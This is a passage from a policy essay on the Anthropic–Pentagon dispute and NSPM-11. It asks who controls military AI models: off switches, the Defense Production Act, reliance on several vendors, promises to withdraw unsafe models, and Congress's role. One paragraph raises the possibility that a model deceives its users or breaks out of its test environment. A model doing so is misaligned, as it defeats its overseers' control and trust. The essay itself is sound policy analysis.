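Microsoft's case is also difficult for anyone who thinks vendors should never cut off a military. The company acted on public evidence that a customer was breaking a rule the customer had accepted, and it disabled only the services involved. Section 2(c) makes no exception for such cases. If Microsoft could disable the same services for an American intelligence agency that depended on them, the agency would not comply with the section, however good Microsoft's reasons were. The agency's remedy is to remove Microsoft's ability to disable the services, and Microsoft would have to take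 its complaint to a court or to Congress.

### Forcing a company to stay

In February, Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act of 1950 against Anthropic. The act lets the president require a company to accept orders he considers necessary for national defense and to fill them before its other orders. Willful refusal is a crime punishable by at most a $10,000 fine and a year in prison. Congress must renew the act periodically.

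The act would work best against a plain withdrawal, for example if a developer stopped selling to the military but kept selling the same model to banks. The government could order the model at the usual price, and the developer would have trouble explaining why it couldn't deliver.

Hegseth wanted to do something harder, to remove limits that Anthropic had attached to its product. Under the Commerce Department's rules for these orders, a company may reject one if the buyer won't meet its regular terms of sale or if it doesn't supply what was ordered. Anthropic could have argued that its usage policy was a regular term. The government could have replied that the company had already given the Pentagon looser terms than other customers, so its terms were negotiable. Anthropic would have had a better argument if the order had required retraining, since it doesn't make a Claude without trained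 refusals. No court had to decide, because Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk instead.

A valid order can make a company deliver a model, but it can't make researchers do their best work on the next one, and some might quit.

The government needs the act less when it already has a copy of the weights. If the license ended and an agency kept using the model, the developer could sue. But a federal statute, 28 U.S.C. 1498, generally limits the owner of a patent or copyright to money when the government uses its work without permission. Courts have not settled whether copyright protects weights, and a trade secret claim would follow different rules. Still, a developer would probably have a better chance of getting paid than of getting a court to order the model deleted from a military network.

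Officials can also pressure a company informally. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* describes a White House intervention over the deployment of Mythos that rested on no specific legal authority. Anthropic could in theory have ignored the request, but doing so would have worsened an already poor relationship. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, called the result "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime". A developer that has sold its model to much of the government, and hopes to sell the next one, would find such a request difficult to refuse. The same pressure would apply to a developer that wanted to withdraw its model from military use.

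### Buying from several vendors

Michael said in September that "one of the mistakes" was that the Pentagon had been "solely reliant on one model". His reason was that the single supplier might have fallen behind its competitors, a risk unrelated to Anthropic's loyalty. NSPM-11 calls for several vendors and orders the military and intelligence agencies to start exchanges for sharing models across separate networks. An agency that loses a model could then look for one that another agency has already installed.

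According to Sankar, by October the department was using models from xAI, OpenAI and Google as well as open-weight models such as Nvidia's Nemotron, and people building applications could choose among them. The open-weight models offer the best protection against withdrawal, because anyone who has downloaded the weights can keep running them whatever the developer does later. They may be less capable than the best commercial models, so a sensible unit might use a commercial model every day and keep an open one as a backup.

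Having several vendors helps less if their models can all fail together. If three models each have a 2% chance of being unavailable in a given week for unrelated reasons, the chance of losing all three at once is 0.02 × 0.02 × 0.02, or one in 125,000. A further 0.5% chance of an event that stops all of them, such as a failure of the cloud they share, raises that to about one in 200, and adding a fourth model on the same cloud would hardly lower it.

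Palantir could be the source of such a failure. Toh and Mullins point out that taxpayers paid to develop the Maven Smart System, but Palantir owns it and licenses it to the military. Replacing Claude with ChatGPT inside Maven did not change the military's dependence on Palantir. Toh and Mullins argue that the government should rebuild its own ability to maintain and oversee parts of its AI infrastructure, starting with data, and accept that this will cost more at first. Section 2(c), which also covers Palantir, seems to require something similar.

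A spare model also has to be ready, which means somebody must already have tested it on the unit's tasks, adapted the prompts and trained people to notice its mistakes. This costs money every month and shows no benefit until something goes wrong, so managers will be tempted to skip it. Going back to manual work is getting less realistic. Sankar said that planning 1,000 strikes for a single day once took 50 people two weeks, and that one person can now do it with AI in four hours. If he is right, and the military gives those 50 people other jobs, it can't quickly get their skills back.

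### Promises to retire unsafe models

Some of developers' public commitments about dangerous models assume that the developer can withdraw a model. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy requires stronger safeguards once a model reaches certain capabilities, such as giving substantial help to someone making biological weapons. Under the October 2024 version, if a released model turned out to need safeguards it lacked and temporary measures were not enough, Anthropic would "de-deploy" the model and replace it with a less capable one. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy, and in February 2026 it loosened its promises about pausing development. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework concentrates instead on the decision to release a model, and requires sufficient safeguards before deployment if the model has "high" capability in a dangerous area.

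Anthropic could never have kept a promise to withdraw a dangerous model from the Pentagon's isolated networks without the department's help, so Section 2(c) makes no difference there. It matters for models on a developer's servers, where the promise and the rule conflict directly. The developer has told the public that it will remove a dangerous model, but the agency has orders to ensure that the developer can't do so without approval, so in practice the developer can only ask the government to withdraw it.

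This weakens the promise more for some dangers than for others. Many of the dangers these policies guard against involve misuse, such as a terrorist asking a chatbot for help with a pathogen. A terrorist is unlikely to have access to a classified network, so a developer could reasonably withdraw a model from the public over such a risk and leave the military's copy running.

Vetting a model's users doesn't stop the model from deceiving them or breaking out of its test environment. A military copy of such a model might be more dangerous than a commercial one because it has access to better intelligence and more consequential tools. The developer is likely to understand the fault first, so an agency deciding whether to approve a withdrawal would be relying on the developer's explanation, possibly at a time when the agency badly wants to keep the model.

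A contract could prepare for this by requiring the developer to report a serious fault within a day or so, and a named official with technical advisers to decide within a few days whether to stop the model, restrict it or accept the risk. The developer could refuse to supply further copies in the meantime. This arrangement would leave the final decision with the government, as section 2(c) requires, and record who made it. Developers could amend their public policies to explain that government copies follow a different procedure, so that readers don't assume developers can keep the commitment alone.

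Some developers may not accept such terms for their most capable models. They could offer the government only a version hosted on their own servers, or delay handing over the weights until they have studied the model longer. Either choice would make Hegseth's 30-day goal for new models harder to meet, but a developer that can't take a model back has good reason to want more time.

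## Who should control a model the military relies on

A developer that hands its weights to the Pentagon can no longer disable the model, but the training it gave the model still determines much of what the model will do. "Control" therefore covers several powers, and an argument that justifies taking one of them from a company may not justify taking another.

### Running, behavior and use

In his half of the Council on Foreign Relations commentary, Nguyen saw two issues in the fight between Anthropic and the Pentagon: who controls a model once it is in use, and what the law lets the model do. How the model behaves is a separate issue, because a developer can give up the ability to disable a model, along with every contract limit, and still deliver one that refuses to discuss targets.

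| Control over | Before NSPM-11: model on the developer's servers | Before NSPM-11: Claude on classified networks | If agencies fully carried out section 2(c) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether it runs | Developer | Government and its contractors | Government |
| How it behaves | Developer | Developer, though the government could reject a new version | Developer, with government approval of material changes |
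| What people use it for | Customer, within the developer's usage policy | Government, within the limits in the contract | Government, and contract limits survive only if they don't count as "preventing use" |

If a model runs on its developer's servers, section 2(c) would transfer the power to shut it off from the developer to the government. Only contractors such as Amazon could shut off Claude on the classified networks, so there the rule would take that power from them instead of from Anthropic.

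The government would gain less control over how a model behaves. An agency that can reject a new version can avoid a bad change, but it can't make the model better at ranking missile launchers. In NSPM-11, Trump told agencies to prioritize research on steerability. Until that research produces something usable, developers will still shape most of a model's behavior.

Anthropic and the Pentagon fought over how the military could use Anthropic's models, which section 2(c) arguably doesn't address. Hegseth's January order to put "any lawful use" into every contract and the threat of termination in section 3(b) do more than section 2(c) to give the government control over use.

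The company that owns the surrounding platform also has some control over how a model behaves. A commentary in War on the Rocks warns about *ontologies*, the definitions a command platform uses to sort data from sensors and intelligence reports. The Pentagon can require standard connections between components and still leave these definitions to the vendor. If a platform labeled every pickup truck with a metal frame in the back as an armed vehicle, replacing Claude with ChatGPT wouldn't help, because both would plan around the same mistake. The commentary recommends that the military keep the authority to change the definitions itself.

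### The case for government control

Michael, Hegseth and the America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank that former Trump officials founded, have all made versions of the following argument:

1. Forces must be able to count on their tools.
2. Elected officials, and the commanders who answer to them, decide on the lawful use of force.
3. A company that can stop or alter a tool shares in that decision.

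If all three are true, no company should have that ability, which is roughly what section 2(c) says. O'Neill (2026) put the conclusion more bluntly in *AFPI files amicus brief supporting government authority in Anthropic case*: "Operational control can't rest with a private permission structure."

Neither side disputes that soldiers need tools that work. Michael said on a podcast that he needed "a reliable, steady partner" who was "not going to wig out in the middle", according to SecurityWeek. Amodei refused Hegseth's terms but promised in the same statement to keep Claude available "for as long as required" on the terms Anthropic had proposed.

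The military can also lose access to a model for reasons other than a vendor's decision. Iranian drone strikes in early 2026 knocked out power to Amazon data centers in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster, protect models from China*. A unit that depended on a model there would have needed a second site, whatever Amazon or the developer had promised. Relying on a model also requires being able to trust its answers. Amodei's objection to autonomous weapons was about this kind of reliability, so a concern for dependable tools doesn't always support the Pentagon's position.

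The claim that elected officials and their commanders decide on lawful force is also less disputed than the rhetoric suggests. Hegseth wrote in his February post that "unelected tech executives" should not determine the destiny of the armed forces. The White House describes a chain of command running from the American people "through their elected President to the warfighter". Amodei had already written that the Department of War, "not private companies, makes military decisions".

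The word "lawful" is the difficulty, because the executive branch's own lawyers usually decide first whether an operation is lawful, and courts may never review a classified one. Elections alone can't justify leaving the word's meaning to the president's staff, since Congress is elected too. Nguyen lists the developer, the executive branch, the courts and Congress as candidates to draw the line, and thinks NSPM-11 leaves the choice open.

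Horowitz approves of the memorandum's emphasis on human responsibility but doubts that this White House will live up to it. He writes that such a system works only if the people enforcing it "respect institutional checks and balances". A court hearing gives his doubt some support. The US District Court for the Northern District of California recorded that Lin asked the government's lawyer whether ending a contract solely to stop criticism of the president would violate the First Amendment, and that the lawyer would not answer yes or no. Bad faith in one administration is a reason for stronger checks on presidents, but it doesn't show that a software company should supply them.

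### Does a vendor with an off switch share in the decision?

The claim that a company shares in military decisions is plainly true if the company can shut off a model the military relies on. Even if it never does, commanders have to plan for the possibility, and the company could use the risk of a shutdown as leverage in a negotiation. Removing off switches is the best-supported part of section 2(c).

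Michael applied the same idea to contract terms. In his March 2 memo, he wrote that Anthropic was trying "to grant itself an operational veto" by insisting on terms stricter than the law. But when both sides know a limit in advance, planners can work around it or buy another model months ahead, just as they plan around the range of an aircraft. The company shares in a particular decision during an operation only if somebody has to ask its permission at the time.

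Michael says Anthropic proposed exactly that. In an interview with Pirate Wires (2026), he recalled its negotiators telling him, "just call me every time something happens". Anthropic called this "patently false", and Michael replied that 20 people in the room could confirm his account. His complaint is a good one if he is right, because nobody can negotiate an exception in the 90 seconds before a missile lands. Otherwise, Anthropic had only set conditions on a sale.

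His complaint about the older contracts is more convincing. He told Pirate Wires that he found 25 pages of things he couldn't do with Anthropic's model, including planning kinetic strikes (attacks with physical weapons such as bombs). He said such a contract should be made with GEICO, the insurance company. A military that can't use a tool to plan strikes has good reason to renegotiate. But Anthropic had dropped most of its restrictions by February, so the old terms are weak evidence about whether the last two restrictions were reasonable.

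Limits that the buyer doesn't know about are a more serious problem. Sharon Swingle, who argued the government's case before the D.C. Circuit, said officials were worried about future "red lines" the department didn't know about, according to Law & Crime. A commander can't plan around a refusal she has never heard of, and a developer that hid one would have made part of her decision for her. Section 2(c) does not expressly require developers to disclose the restrictions they train into a model. A contract could require this disclosure, which would address Swingle's worry better than a ban on off switches.

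### Selling with conditions

AFPI's Thayer wrote that a company may criticize the government "and decline its business", but he objects to a company that becomes embedded in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations". Amodei called it the department's "prerogative" to choose contractors that share its vision. Both accept that a developer can refuse to sell to the military and that the Pentagon can choose another vendor, but they disagree about whether a developer can attach conditions to a sale.

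O'Neill argues that conditions become unacceptable once a company is "materially intertwined with national-security operations". A developer's right to set terms would then weaken as its product became more useful. A company could sign a contract with two limits, succeed, and then be told that its success had made the limits a danger to the country. The government also contributed to this situation by accepting the terms and letting itself depend on a single model.

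Four technology trade associations supported Anthropic in TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026), filed two weeks after the judges declined to suspend the designation. They pointed out that Congress has told agencies for more than 30 years to buy commercial technology where they can, and that such sales traditionally use commercial terms. They warned that if a disagreement over terms can turn into a national security finding, suppliers "will rationally recalculate" whether government work is worth the risk.

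The associations wrote about the supply-chain designation before NSPM-11 existed, but section 3(b) could have a similar effect if refusing a contract term counts as bad conduct. Their members also have an interest in keeping their own terms. Large suppliers have shown little sign of leaving so far, since eight companies signed classified agreements within weeks of the brief. The effect may be greater on smaller firms, which can't afford the lawyers or the loss of one big customer. Horowitz also asks how the country benefits if it loses the talent and technology of a leading AI company.

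Some people share the Pentagon's worry about dependence and want a more ambitious remedy than section 2(c). Dees (2026), in *A retired general's warning*, says in his subtitle that America can't fight the AI arms race "on tech it doesn't control". Toh and Mullins trace the problem to the 1970s and 1980s, when the government began to give up its own ability to develop weapons and maintain systems. During World War II, by contrast, government planners set prices and wages and told industry what to make. Toh and Mullins write that the military now mostly rents its AI, which limits its ability to oversee the models and data behind life-and-death decisions.

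In their view, taking the off switch away from Palantir would not restore democratic control if only Palantir's engineers understood the system. An agency that controlled every switch but lacked that understanding would still have to rely on what the vendor told it. Rebuilding the government's own expertise, as they propose, seems a better way to reduce dependence on vendors than moving from one vendor to eight, but it would take years, and the military is using the vendors' models now.

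### The case for a continuing developer role

The D.C. Circuit lists 15 outside briefs supporting Anthropic and one, from Thayer, supporting the government. Those supporting Anthropic include one from former service secretaries and retired senior officers, one from employees of OpenAI and Google, and one from Catholic moral theologians. But the count is weak evidence about who should control military AI, because a person can think the designation was unlawful without wanting Anthropic to have any say over operations. There are three separate arguments for giving developers a continuing role.

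**Developers know how their models fail.** Amodei told CBS News that "we are the ones who see this technology on the front line." A developer knows how it trained the model, what went wrong in testing, and what millions of ordinary users complain about. Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reports that government lawyers told Lin AI models are "staggeringly enormous and opaque." They were explaining why the department had to trust its supplier, but this is also a reason to want the supplier's advice. Without that advice, Michael warned in his memo of a remote shutdown that Anthropic could have told him was impossible.

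But a developer doesn't know everything that matters. It can't see what analysts type on a classified network, and it may not know how a particular enemy disguises its launchers. Suppose a model scans 10,000 vehicles a day, of which 10 are missile launchers. It finds all 10 but also wrongly flags 1% of the others, or about 100 trucks, so only one in 11 flagged vehicles is a launcher. The developer may know the 1% figure from its tests, but it doesn't know how many launchers are on the road. The commander has an estimate of that number and knows whether a drone is free to take a second look. If the developer tells her the error rate, she can use the model to choose where to send the drone and refuse to let the model fire weapons.

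A vendor's superior knowledge of its model supports a duty to warn, which is weaker than a right to forbid. Similarly, in American medicine, a drug's manufacturer has to describe the known risks on the label, but a doctor may lawfully prescribe the drug for a use that regulators haven't approved.

Anthropic could reply that people in a hurry ignore labels. In his own strategy, Hegseth accepts the risks of "imperfect alignment" for the sake of speed, and nobody can undo a strike on the wrong truck. Amodei wrote that Anthropic "will not knowingly provide" a product that endangers soldiers and civilians. That is a good reason to decline to sell a model for autonomous weapons, but a much weaker reason to keep control of a model after selling it, because by then the commander may be relying on it for something the developer never considered.

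**Government approval may come late or never.** NSPM-11 sets no deadline for approving a change and doesn't name an approver. Officials may also have a reason to delay, because approving a bad update could end their career, while delaying a fix may have no consequences for them. A developer that could install an urgent safeguard without approval would avoid this delay.

But the developer might install the safeguard in the middle of an operation it knows nothing about. A duty officer with authority to install emergency fixes would remove most of the delay without this risk. It is harder to handle an agency that learns of a dangerous fault and decides to accept it, perhaps for a bad reason, when the developer may be the only outsider who knows.

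EPIC, the privacy group, notes that NSPM-11 has no framework for protecting rights like the one that came with Biden's memorandum. That framework prohibited some uses of AI, identified others that needed extra scrutiny, and set minimum practices for managing risk. NSPM-11 rescinded the memorandum and its associated guidance. EPIC didn't discuss the rule on vendors, but its criticism is relevant because a developer now has fewer public standards to point to if an agency rejects its warning.

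A developer in that position needs someone else to tell. A contract could let it report a serious fault to the agency's inspector general and to the intelligence or armed services committees in Congress if officials hadn't acted within, say, ten days. The government would still decide whether to shut the model off, but an official who ignored the warning would have to explain why to someone outside the chain of command. Trump's November order on contractors and Congress makes such a clause harder to get.

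**A vendor's refusal can be a check where the law lags behind technology.** Amodei's example was that the government can buy data on Americans without a warrant. In a January essay, which became part of the court record, he called for a hard line against "AI abuses within democracies".

Michael found this hypocritical. He told Pirate Wires that AI companies themselves buy databases and "scrape the internet at mass scale", yet wanted to stop him from doing the same. He added that the Pentagon was not the FBI and that mass surveillance was "not our business". His first reply overlooks that an AI company, unlike the government, can't arrest anyone or send soldiers. His second describes the department's intentions, which could change with the next secretary. If mass surveillance really isn't the department's business, a clause against it would barely restrict it.

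Dorf on Law's *Thanks to Anthropic for Exposing the Trump/Hegseth Plans for Mass Surveillance* (2026) argues that mass surveillance is unlawful and that autonomous weapons under current conditions would probably violate international law because they would do so little to protect civilians. A contract for "any lawful purpose" would then already exclude both, so it is puzzling that the parties fought so hard over naming them. One explanation is that the Pentagon reads the law more permissively. A written limit would have replaced its reading with terms both sides had agreed to.

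Anthropic's refusal did little to check the government, though. It may have kept Claude out of two uses, but OpenAI signed a deal within hours and the Pentagon found other models. A single developer can't stop a use if its competitors will allow it. The refusal did more by making the issue public, since most people had never heard that the government could buy their location records.

A company that can refuse to help with surveillance can also refuse to help defend an ally, as Musk's decision on Starlink coverage near Crimea showed, and voters can't remove its chief executive. People who admire Anthropic's two limits might not accept two limits chosen by Musk. This is a strong objection to letting developers intervene after delivery, but a weaker one to letting them state their conditions before a sale, when the government can still decline to buy.

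Neither side's preferred arrangement guarantees good judgment. Another article in Tech Policy Press argues that Anthropic and the Pentagon both ignored international humanitarian law, which limits what they can do whatever their contract says. It accuses US forces of war crimes in Iran, alleging that they approved AI-generated targets en masse. The military says people make the final decisions, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*. Both accounts could be accurate in a narrow sense, because an officer who approves a target every few seconds is still making the final decision. A rule about who can disable the model would not make that officer review targets more slowly.

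### Why Congress should set the limits

Both sides' arguments support legislation. Amodei complains that the law has fallen behind, and Congress can update it. Michael objected to Anthropic's limits because Congress writes laws and companies don't, so he would have little basis for calling the same limits undemocratic if Congress wrote them. A statute could also, in principle, accomplish the task described by Rostoum, of the Center for European Policy Analysis, which is to use private technology for national security without "ceding control to corporate actors or eroding democratic freedoms".

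Nguyen says most directly that the authority to set limits on national security AI "belongs with Congress". He wants lawmakers to put the main parts of NSPM-11 into defense and intelligence legislation. His list includes the revised rules on autonomous weapons, the assurance requirements, the ban on unlawful domestic surveillance, and money for staff, computing and independent testing. Horowitz also wants Congress to use the annual defense bill to keep a close watch on AI. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* notes that some lawmakers have called for Congress to set rules for the department's use of AI, autonomous weapons or both.

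Some coverage of NSPM-11 mentioned Senator Elizabeth Warren's call for hearings on Trump's AI policy. In the letter that The Next Web describes, she objected that a separate executive order made government review of new models voluntary, giving companies a "free pass at the expense of Americans’ safety and security". She also criticized loopholes in chip export controls. Neither complaint was about section 2(c). If anything, she wanted the government to have more power over AI companies.

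Copying the memorandum into law would settle little by itself. A ban on "unlawful" surveillance forbids only what other laws already forbid, so Congress would have to specify whether an agency needs a warrant to buy Americans' location records and analyze them in bulk. Congress would also have to specify whom the law protects. NSPM-11 refers to the privacy of "American citizens", and EPIC objects that constitutional rights and privacy protections also cover noncitizens who count as US persons.

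A law on weapons might be easier to write than the dispute suggests. In Michael's examples of the drone swarm and the hypersonic missile, the machine would be firing at other machines. By his own account, Anthropic was willing to make exceptions for such cases. The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons also waives an extra senior review for some supervised systems that defend bases against sudden attacks. Congress could allow automatic defense against unmanned weapons and require a human decision before an attack on people. This would leave difficult cases, such as a missile launcher with a crew, but far fewer of them.

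Michael's best argument against Anthropic's exceptions was that he couldn't foresee every exception that "a three-million-person department" would need. A Senate committee couldn't either, so a statute that listed permitted uses would soon be out of date. The statute would work better if it set a few prohibitions and let the president authorize urgent exceptions, which he would have to report to Congress within days. The company's judgment would then play no part in the 90 seconds, and elected officials outside the executive branch would learn what had happened.

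Horowitz points to a problem that is harder to solve, the growing concern that parts of the administration "might not feel bound" by rules Congress sets. Congress can respond by withholding money or holding hearings, but only if it knows about a violation. A developer is badly placed to report one. Anthropic, for example, could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do.

Suppose Congress did require a warrant for bulk analysis of purchased location data, and an analyst without one asked a model on a classified network to list everyone who had been at a protest. The request would no longer be a "lawful use", so developers would not need their own clauses to prohibit it. But a model that had not been trained to object would still produce the list. Congress would find out only if the agency kept records of the analyst's requests and an inspector general had the staff, clearances and independence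 to read them.
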